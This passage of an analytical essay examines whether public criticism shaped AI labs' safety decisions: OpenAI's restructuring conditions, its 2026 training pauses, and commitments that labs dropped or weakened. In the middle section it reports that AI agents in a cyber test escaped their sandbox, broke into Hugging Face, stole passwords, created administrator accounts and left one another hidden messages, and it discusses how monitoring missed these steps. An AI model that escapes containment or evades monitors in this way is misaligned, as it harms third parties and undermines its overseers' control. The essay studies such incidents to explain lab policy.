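In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) said it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. It needed the two officials' consent, so it would probably have thanked them in any case. Ten days later, it told Bonta that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions" and echoed the legal arguments of OpenAI's competitors. Delaware's account is more informative because it says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. They too had a reason to claim credit, but they also had the power to go to court and block the plan.

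The attorneys general would probably have forced some kind of retreat even without the letter, but it may have strengthened their position. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped organise the campaign, believes that public advocacy encouraged the officials to stand up to a very well-funded opponent. He is not a neutral witness, but his theory is plausible, since elected officials have less to fear from a fight when Nobel laureates publicly support them.

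### From the May announcement to the October terms

OpenAI conceded less in its May reversal than the headlines suggested. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. In a follow-up letter on 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025) objected that OpenAI hadn't explained what "control" meant. A controlling shareholder can normally elect directors and sometimes remove them, but it doesn't run the company. The new company's directors would still have to weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests, and OpenAI had now confirmed it would abolish the profit cap.

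The campaigners therefore made a narrower request. They wanted the new company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, to put the mission above all other interests. They also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit, including the power to fire the company's directors and executives, or another way to enforce the mission that was at least as strong as existing oversight by the attorneys general.

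Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring in late October 2025, after OpenAI had accepted 20 conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware set them out. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan. Its main findings are:

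| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Full management control | No | Can veto safety and security decisions; appoints directors and can fire them |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |
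| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charter's promise to stop and assist a rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The campaigners judged the revised plan a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The December plan is the right baseline for assessing whether criticism changed what OpenAI was about to do.

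Some of the terms closely match the campaigners' requests. The certificate of incorporation now requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, which is part of what the campaigners asked for in May. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

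But the officials could have found these ideas elsewhere. OpenAI's 2019 operating agreement already put the mission and Charter above profit, so a negotiator could have taken that principle from there without seeing the campaigners' letters. Jennings also hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and her office says it focused on the mission and nonprofit control from the start. Some conditions were unrelated to the campaign's demands, such as keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California and continuing to reduce risks to teenagers. The letters probably informed the terms, but only the offices' drafts and correspondence could show how much.

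The attorneys general had far more leverage than the signatories of 2023 because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure. It had raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt if it failed to restructure, as the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim explains in an essay on OpenAI's new structure. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the deal. Accepting 20 conditions was a small concession with that much money at stake, and OpenAI did not have to give up what investors cared about most. The profit cap disappeared, the nonprofit lost its exclusive right to govern AGI, and the attorneys general did not require any director to leave.

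### Whether the concessions held

In September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 provisions of the agreements. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed" compliant, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated one as partially compliant, three as potentially noncompliant and one as uncertain. The deadlines for the remaining two had not yet passed. One of these required OpenAI to name, by late October, a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The campaigners have an interest in finding fault, which makes the five compliant ratings more credible, but counting the eight presumed ratings as compliant too would overstate what anyone outside OpenAI knows.

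One of the five passes was for the safety committee's power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified under oath that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Few other promises in this field come with evidence that a lab delayed a model because someone with a duty to the public told it to.

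Those delays can't be credited entirely to the restructuring, because the committee existed before October 2025 and the attorneys general preserved its powers rather than creating them. It is also unclear from Kolter's testimony when the delays happened or which models they affected. The campaign may have protected a working safeguard, but nobody knows whether the December plan would have weakened the committee.

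Kolter was testifying in Musk's lawsuit, which ended in May 2026 when the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The lawsuit could still have been a cause of the May 2025 reversal, since OpenAI couldn't have known then that it would win.

The three provisions rated potentially noncompliant are the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The campaigners found no evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. Its safety committee consists of part-time board members, who in 2026 had to oversee OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach.

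Ebrahim is more pessimistic. He argues that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control when it accepted a 26% stake, and that the attorneys general failed to protect OpenAI's commitment to safety. His first claim is mistaken about control, because the nonprofit's special shares let it appoint every director regardless of how much of the company it owns. His argument is stronger when he asks how the nonprofit's directors can oversee the company when all but one of them also sit on the company's board.

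Ebrahim also found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The new wording matches the purpose in its articles of incorporation as amended in 2020, which the campaigners quoted in April 2025. The edit may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it didn't change the legal purpose that the attorneys general enforce.

### The lawmakers' letter to Google and the superintelligence statement

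In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had given the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish a safety document until weeks later, or a more detailed one until the end of April. The signatories wanted Google to publish safety reports when it releases a model and to name the outside bodies that had tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it did not announce a new deadline for publishing the reports.

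The signatories had a legitimate complaint, but the Seoul commitments were hard to enforce. The companies had promised to be transparent about their testing without setting a publication date, and Google described the March version as experimental. The report was already out by August, so the letter could only affect future models. British lawmakers can regulate Google in principle, but sixty of them can't pass a law. Google also wasn't seeking their approval for anything, whereas Bonta and Jennings were considering an application from OpenAI.

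In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses human abilities. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. No frontier lab stopped working towards superintelligence. The commitments that several of them made in the White House Accord eleven months later fell far short of a ban.

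The superintelligence statement collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Not for Private Gain's April letter had about 35 individual signatories, and it is the only one of the three whose main demand was even partly met. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether signatures matter, because the two larger campaigns also asked for much more. But it fits Brayden King's finding that the number of people who sign a petition matters less than the attention it gets. Here, the attention that mattered came from two officials whose consent OpenAI needed.

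## OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had never before paused development over safety. Exactly three weeks before the announcement, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had published a letter about slowing AI development. The timing alone does not show that this letter succeeded where the 2023 pause letter had failed.

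But OpenAI stopped several different things that summer, on different dates, and some of the stops came before the letter.

| Date (2026) | Statements and outside events | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI system broke into its servers | |
| 20–21 July | | Finds that its own models were responsible, restricts research and tells the public |
| 23–25 July | AI executives call for more details | Shuts down the research model mainly responsible |
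| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Publishes more details |
| By about 4 August | | Begins a two-week pause in training models meant for release |
| 7 August | | Says its next model, Astra, may have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks; pauses some work on it |
| Week before 18 August | Senator Bernie Sanders asks labs to pause; Anthropic says it has no need to | |
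| 18 August | | Announces the two-week pause; keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | | Restarts the large run |
| 3 September | | Releases Astra |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist publishes an essay on the dangers of racing | |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 11 September | | Press reports that it wants binding national rules |
| 20 September | | Begins a second pause |
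| 29 September | Companies sign an accord with President Trump | Signs |
| 1 October | | Ends the second pause |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. From 8 July, AI agents running an unreleased research model exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied the sandbox with software, and got online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. By 13 July they had obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller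 part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. This account comes from OpenAI's later technical report.

The report also describes earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. The responders took it offline, blocked some of the weak points, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

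OpenAI stopped for two days when the damage was private and for weeks when it was public. Publicity could explain the stronger response, but so could two other differences. The later intrusion was worse, because the agents had broken into another company, and more senior people knew about it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that its agents were leaving each other messages.

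### What OpenAI stopped before the letter

OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says that "immediately following" the incident, the company halted research runs in which an advanced model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

According to the technical report, on 20 July OpenAI blocked the cyber test and initially cut off outside network access for every task in the affected research environment. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the intrusion. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more little-used version. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it acknowledged that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

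OpenAI had restricted another experiment by then. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the company had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

The letter appeared on 28 July, so its publication cannot have caused any of these decisions. OpenAI's leaders probably knew about it sooner, since its organisers had to circulate a text before collecting signatures. But OpenAI had enough reason to act on 20 July without a draft petition, because its responders spent the first hours of that day deleting 22 administrator accounts that its own models had created.

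### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Mowshowitz reproduces the letter's full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories. They warned that labs might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

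The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself. OpenAI's pause in August was therefore a poor match for the request. OpenAI slowed down by itself, which the signatories had described as very hard for a company to do, and before the international tools they wanted existed.

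The letter is also an awkward example of outside commentary, because some of its signatories help decide what their companies do. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two OpenAI executives, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen. If Pachocki signed a letter about pacing in July and supported a pause in August, the simplest explanation is that he was worried both times.

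OpenAI described its two-week pause as "pacing model development", and Forlini noticed that "pacing" echoed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the day after the letter's publication that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, which makes the echo weaker evidence that the letter influenced the company.

The letter probably did affect how OpenAI presented the pause. Before the announcement, Pachocki told reporters that labs and countries needed ways to coordinate "this sort of pacing", which is very close to what he and the other signatories had requested. Without the letter, OpenAI might have described the same two weeks as routine security maintenance.

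### When the two-week pause began

The pause that made headlines applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, so it went well beyond shutting down the research model that had attacked Hugging Face. This is the decision the letter could most plausibly have influenced. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement when the pause began, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says only that it came after the incident.

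OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August. It is very unlikely to have begun before 20 July, when OpenAI discovered what its models had done. Eight of the 16 possible starting dates fall on or after the day of the letter. If each date were equally likely, there would be a 50% chance that the letter came first, so the dates alone can't rule out that the letter influenced the pause.

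Altman's remarks in late July are slight evidence of why OpenAI paused training. He said that the breach had forced the company to pause, though Forkast understood this to mean training of the model responsible, which had stopped on 25 July. OpenAI's work during the two weeks is better evidence. It isolated training runs from the internet and from one another, tested its defences and extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which models used tools. These measures addressed weaknesses that the intrusion had exposed. OpenAI would have needed to take them even if nobody had written a letter, and some were difficult to carry out while training continued.

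OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which seems to contradict this explanation. But it was talking about the safeguards rather than the pause, and it added that the incident had made the work more urgent. Some of the work had started earlier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had begun designing a more secure sandbox in the first quarter of the year. The company also had a reason to present the safeguards as part of a plan, because otherwise it would have had to admit that it acted only because of a break-in. In any case, the other reason OpenAI gave was the growing ability of its models, and it didn't mention its critics.

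B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reported that Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to pause development, in the week before OpenAI announced its pause. The pause had started before he wrote, so his letter could not have caused it, even though the timing of the announcement suggests a link.

### The promise to stop at the Critical threshold

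OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. That requirement may not explain the whole August slowdown, because the two-week pause had probably begun before OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

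OpenAI's next step was the clearer case of invoking the promise. After deciding it could not rule out Critical capabilities, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standard and let the rest continue. A strict reader of the framework might have expected OpenAI to stop all work on Astra first. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards the same day.

By 29 July several outside safety experts had told *Fortune* that the attack on Hugging Face might have crossed the Critical threshold. They came closer than "Pacing the Frontier" did to arguing that OpenAI should keep its commitment to stop. OpenAI invoked that commitment at least nine days after they spoke, but for a different model. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given that designation to the model that broke into Hugging Face.

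The experts might still have made OpenAI more cautious about Astra, since the framework leaves room for judgment in a close case. But if they had pushed the company into a premature finding, later tests should have shown that Astra was less dangerous than feared, and they showed the opposite. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of flaws, it found and used two that nobody had reported. It also built an attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding.

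These are OpenAI's own results, and a company can have commercial reasons to advertise how powerful its next product is. But they are enough to explain the decision without assuming that commentators influenced it.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August while it set higher standards for the training environment. It released Astra six days later, 27 days after the first warning about the model, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. The precautions delayed OpenAI's work and included monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it was checking. The delay was much shorter than the six months that the 2023 signatories had wanted, and it applied to only one company.

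Critics may have had more effect on what OpenAI disclosed. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. Four days later, OpenAI revealed that the flaw was in Artifactory and that its models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI had already promised to share more, so the calls probably did no more than hasten this update. It had still not published its full technical report by 18 August.

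### Staff, investors and officials

Several other pressures might have made OpenAI more willing to stop.

Worry about losing staff could explain why OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold and publicised the fact, but it adds little to the explanation of the emergency measures in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four recent departures, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. He may be right, and 350 OpenAI employees had just signed a letter saying that the world might need to buy time. But Freedman doesn't work at OpenAI, and Axios doesn't say why the four left.

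OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. ThePrint reported that Altman had to discuss the company's "missteps" and the loss of senior staff in an interview with *Time* ahead of the sale. A second break-in would have frightened investors, which gave OpenAI a reason to stop training until the sandbox was secure. But investors also want new products, and OpenAI was delaying its most important one. It is unclear which consideration was stronger. Anthropic was preparing a share sale at the same time and didn't pause its training, so the prospect of a sale was not enough by itself to cause a pause.

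The government probably mattered more. In June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and it then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Altman said in early July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). In the first week of August the administration briefed companies on a new process for reviewing models before release. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*).

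OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that officials would delay Astra if it didn't. A company loses very little by volunteering for a delay that the government would have imposed anyway, and it may earn some goodwill. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans. This explanation fits the delay of Astra's release better than the pause in training, because the review process was about models that companies wanted to release.

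### Anthropic, which kept training

If the letter had been the main cause of OpenAI's pause, Anthropic should have been at least as likely to stop. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive signed it. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff) and 350 at OpenAI (3.3%). In June, Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. It had also just had its own incident, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests.

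Anthropic concluded in a report published on 14 August that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some evaluations over the summer while they added monitoring. Anthropic did not, however, announce any pause in training.

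Other differences between the two companies explain their choices better than the letter does. OpenAI's models had broken out of their sandboxes, while Anthropic's had used internet access that someone had given them by mistake, which is easier to fix. OpenAI also had a model near a threshold at which it had promised to stop development. In February, Anthropic had removed its own unconditional promise to pause.

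This comparison shows that a letter signed by over a thousand people, including Anthropic's chief executive, was not enough to make Anthropic stop training. The company's leaders could sign it without contradicting themselves because it said that no company could easily slow down alone. The letter may still have affected OpenAI, since such a letter might influence only a company that has recently had a serious accident.

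### Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common practice until the industry agreed on shared standards. According to AInauten's summary of the essay, also titled *An Alien Mind*, he wanted commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become legal requirements enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

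Pachocki helps set OpenAI's policy, so he doesn't count as a commentator on it. His essay is valuable here mainly because it shows what one of OpenAI's most senior people already believed before the much more famous statement was made.

That statement came on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, and he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. On Wednesday Senator Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI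 development.

Few statements about AI safety can have reached so many people so quickly, but Coxon was not the only person giving the public reasons to worry in an unusually busy week. On 2 September, Altman had told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Two days later, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the labs to coordinate on pacing development in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

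### OpenAI's call for binding rules

The first notable change after Coxon's post was OpenAI's call for binding national AI safety rules, which Euronews reported on 11 September (*OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). A company can write a policy statement in three days, so the post could have influenced this one.

However, Pachocki had asked for mandatory requirements two days before Coxon resigned. Pachocki's proposal is also closer to the new position than Coxon's post, which mainly accused the labs of recklessness. Altman was already talking to White House officials in July about the need to slow development as models grew more powerful. Coxon therefore can't have given OpenAI the idea. He may have hastened the announcement, because 100 million people had just heard OpenAI described as irresponsible, which gave it a reason to release its proposals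 early. OpenAI may equally have scheduled the announcement to follow Astra's release and Pachocki's essay.

Calling for a law is also much easier for a company than obeying one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A national law might suit OpenAI better than a different law in each state. If Coxon did cause a real change in OpenAI's policy, the company's lobbyists should respond differently to the next audit bill.

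### The second pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again on 20 September, twelve days after Coxon's post. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the pause to a research model having gained limited access to the internet.

Twelve days is not a striking interval for that summer. OpenAI had begun at least three separate slowdowns in the 50 days before Coxon resigned: the emergency measures of 20 July, the two-week pause, and the restrictions on Astra. If slowdowns had continued at that rate and at random times, the chance of another within 12 days of any given date would have been

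1 − exp(−3 × 12/50) ≈ 51%.

The figure is rough because slowdowns come in clusters. By that figure, even if Coxon's post had been certain to produce a pause, the timing would be only about twice as likely if the post had influence as if it had none.

The post could only have affected how strictly OpenAI responded to the model gaining internet access, and OpenAI had already changed its procedures in August. Staff were now expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. In June, they had let a test continue after a similar warning. The intrusion into Hugging Face is the obvious reason for the stricter rule, which was in force three weeks before Coxon resigned.

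Coxon might have made the pause longer or broader. Executives who had just spent a week answering questions about recklessness may have preferred to stop everything rather than one run. No direct evidence supports this, and OpenAI had technical reasons for a thorough stop. Its frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Coxon's post most likely only coincided with the second pause.

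If Coxon's post could halt training, it was more likely to do so at Anthropic than at OpenAI. He had just left Anthropic, his colleagues there had publicly agreed with him, and his departure was a more immediate problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI. There is no sign that the post halted training at Anthropic.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post. He is more likely to have hastened the accord than either of the other two developments. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk after his resignation, and politicians respond to public attention more directly than engineers do. The midterm elections were also five weeks away, and an administration that had resisted binding rules could use a voluntary agreement to show voters that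 it was doing something.

But the administration had been moving towards an arrangement with the labs since June, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing their models. Officials were briefing companies on the details a month before Coxon resigned. The accord also has little to do with his complaint, which was about the race itself. On the day he posted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," arguing that China would not. The companies later agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, which they can do without slowing the training of any model.

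The auditors are closer to what Pachocki had asked for, though he wanted legal requirements and the accord is voluntary. "Pacing the Frontier" had asked the US government to support an international effort. The accord was the government's best opportunity to respond, but it produced an agreement with American companies. If the letter or Coxon's resignation influenced the accord, each probably had more effect on when the administration acted than on what it asked the companies to do.

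## Commitments weakened or dropped despite criticism

Google removed its ban on AI weapons in February 2025. Two months later OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Critics objected each time, and each lab kept its new wording. It is less clear whether OpenAI has dropped its promise to help a rival that is close to building AGI, because it published new principles without that promise but left the old document in place.

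### Google's ban on AI weapons

Google's ban on AI for weapons plainly resulted from protest, so it shows how long such a concession can last. Project Maven used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. After the press reported this in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and six days later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

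The principles were narrower than the demand, covering only technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment. But Google had been content with the contract until its employees learned of it, and it then gave up the contract and a line of business.

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed the campaigns' success to AI researchers' shared culture and to their bargaining power, since companies wanted to hire more researchers than they could find. He thought the prospects for further activism were uncertain because both could change.

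On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its list of forbidden AI uses, which had stood for six years and eight months, with a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on national security. Human Rights Watch and some Google employees objected, but Google did not restore the list.

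Protesting employees had lost their influence at Google by 2024, even though they made up about the same share of staff as in 2018. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google kept them. The 4,000 signatories of 2018 had also been about 5% of Google's workforce. In spring 2024 Google also fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

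Top AI researchers were no easier to find in 2024 than in 2018, but those who objected to military work had fewer places to go. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through the software company Palantir. A threat to resign is weaker when the most attractive rivals also have military customers. This would explain how a company could drop a concession while researchers remained scarce, but it is an inference from the dates, and Belfield did not test it.

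Nobody outside Google could enforce the ban. It depended on employees who would protest if Google broke it, and many of those who had won it had left by 2025. Their victory also did not stop Project Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that depended on a rival's actions, provided that overall risk would not meaningfully rise and that OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival.

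Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and OpenAI's filters stop 900 of them. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no filters, and 80% of the 900 use that one instead. OpenAI's filters now prevent 180 people from doing harm, although they still cost as much and annoy as many innocent users as before.

The objection is that every lab can reason this way. Once OpenAI has lowered its safeguards to just above those of the most reckless company, a third lab can cite two competitors to justify lowering its own. The requirement not to raise overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it meets that requirement, at a time when it is losing customers to a less careful rival.

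A few days before the change, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days rather than months to examine new models, so critics were already accusing the company of rushing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained publicly that the new framework also dropped a requirement to test specially fine-tuned versions of models, and that OpenAI had not included this in its list of changes. OpenAI kept the new framework until it announced a rewrite 16 months later, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

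This case is only moderate evidence against influence. There is no public record of OpenAI using the exception, so critics were asking it to give up an option that might never matter. But withdrawing the exception would have placed little burden on OpenAI in the short run, which makes its refusal harder to explain by that burden alone. The reversals over exit agreements and Claude Fable 5 concerned things already happening to identifiable people, whereas the exception was for a future emergency and had not yet affected anyone who could complain.

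OpenAI may also have taken the idea from a competitor. In October 2024, Anthropic had added a footnote to its policy that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Despite that footnote, Anthropic's promise to pause was the best known in the industry. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

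| Situation | Before 24 February 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | The general promise applied | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | The general promise applied | Delay until it matches them |
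| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No specific promise | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after newer models had come out. Governments had done little, and future models would need some safeguards that no single company could provide. The research institute RAND had said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

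Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have violated the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a strange reason to relax the rule. When Anthropic couldn't tell in May 2025 whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed one, it switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The argument about competition is better, but Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen".

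However, the old promise was about to become harder to keep. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the promise. Its defenders can fairly say that changing a rule in advance is more honest than breaking it. Its critics can reply that a promise to stop is worthless if the company withdraws it as the time to stop approaches.

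The Pentagon's ultimatum became public on the same day, but it probably didn't cause the rewrite. The dispute was about military uses of Claude that the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't cover. Anthropic needed its board's approval for the new policy, and could hardly have drafted the whole document in response to that week's news. It also refused the Pentagon's demand two days later and lost the contract. At most, the dispute may have affected when Anthropic published the policy.

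Most critics learned of the change when it took effect, so the case is better evidence of whether an outcry could reverse it than of whether one could have prevented it. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July without restoring the promise. The closest it came was one of the clarifications that readers prompted in April, about its freedom to pause even where the policy does not require it. In the July text, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is better than no statement, but nobody could prove that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

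In February, Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Critics will have more information about what Anthropic is doing, but the commitment they can hold it to is weaker.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

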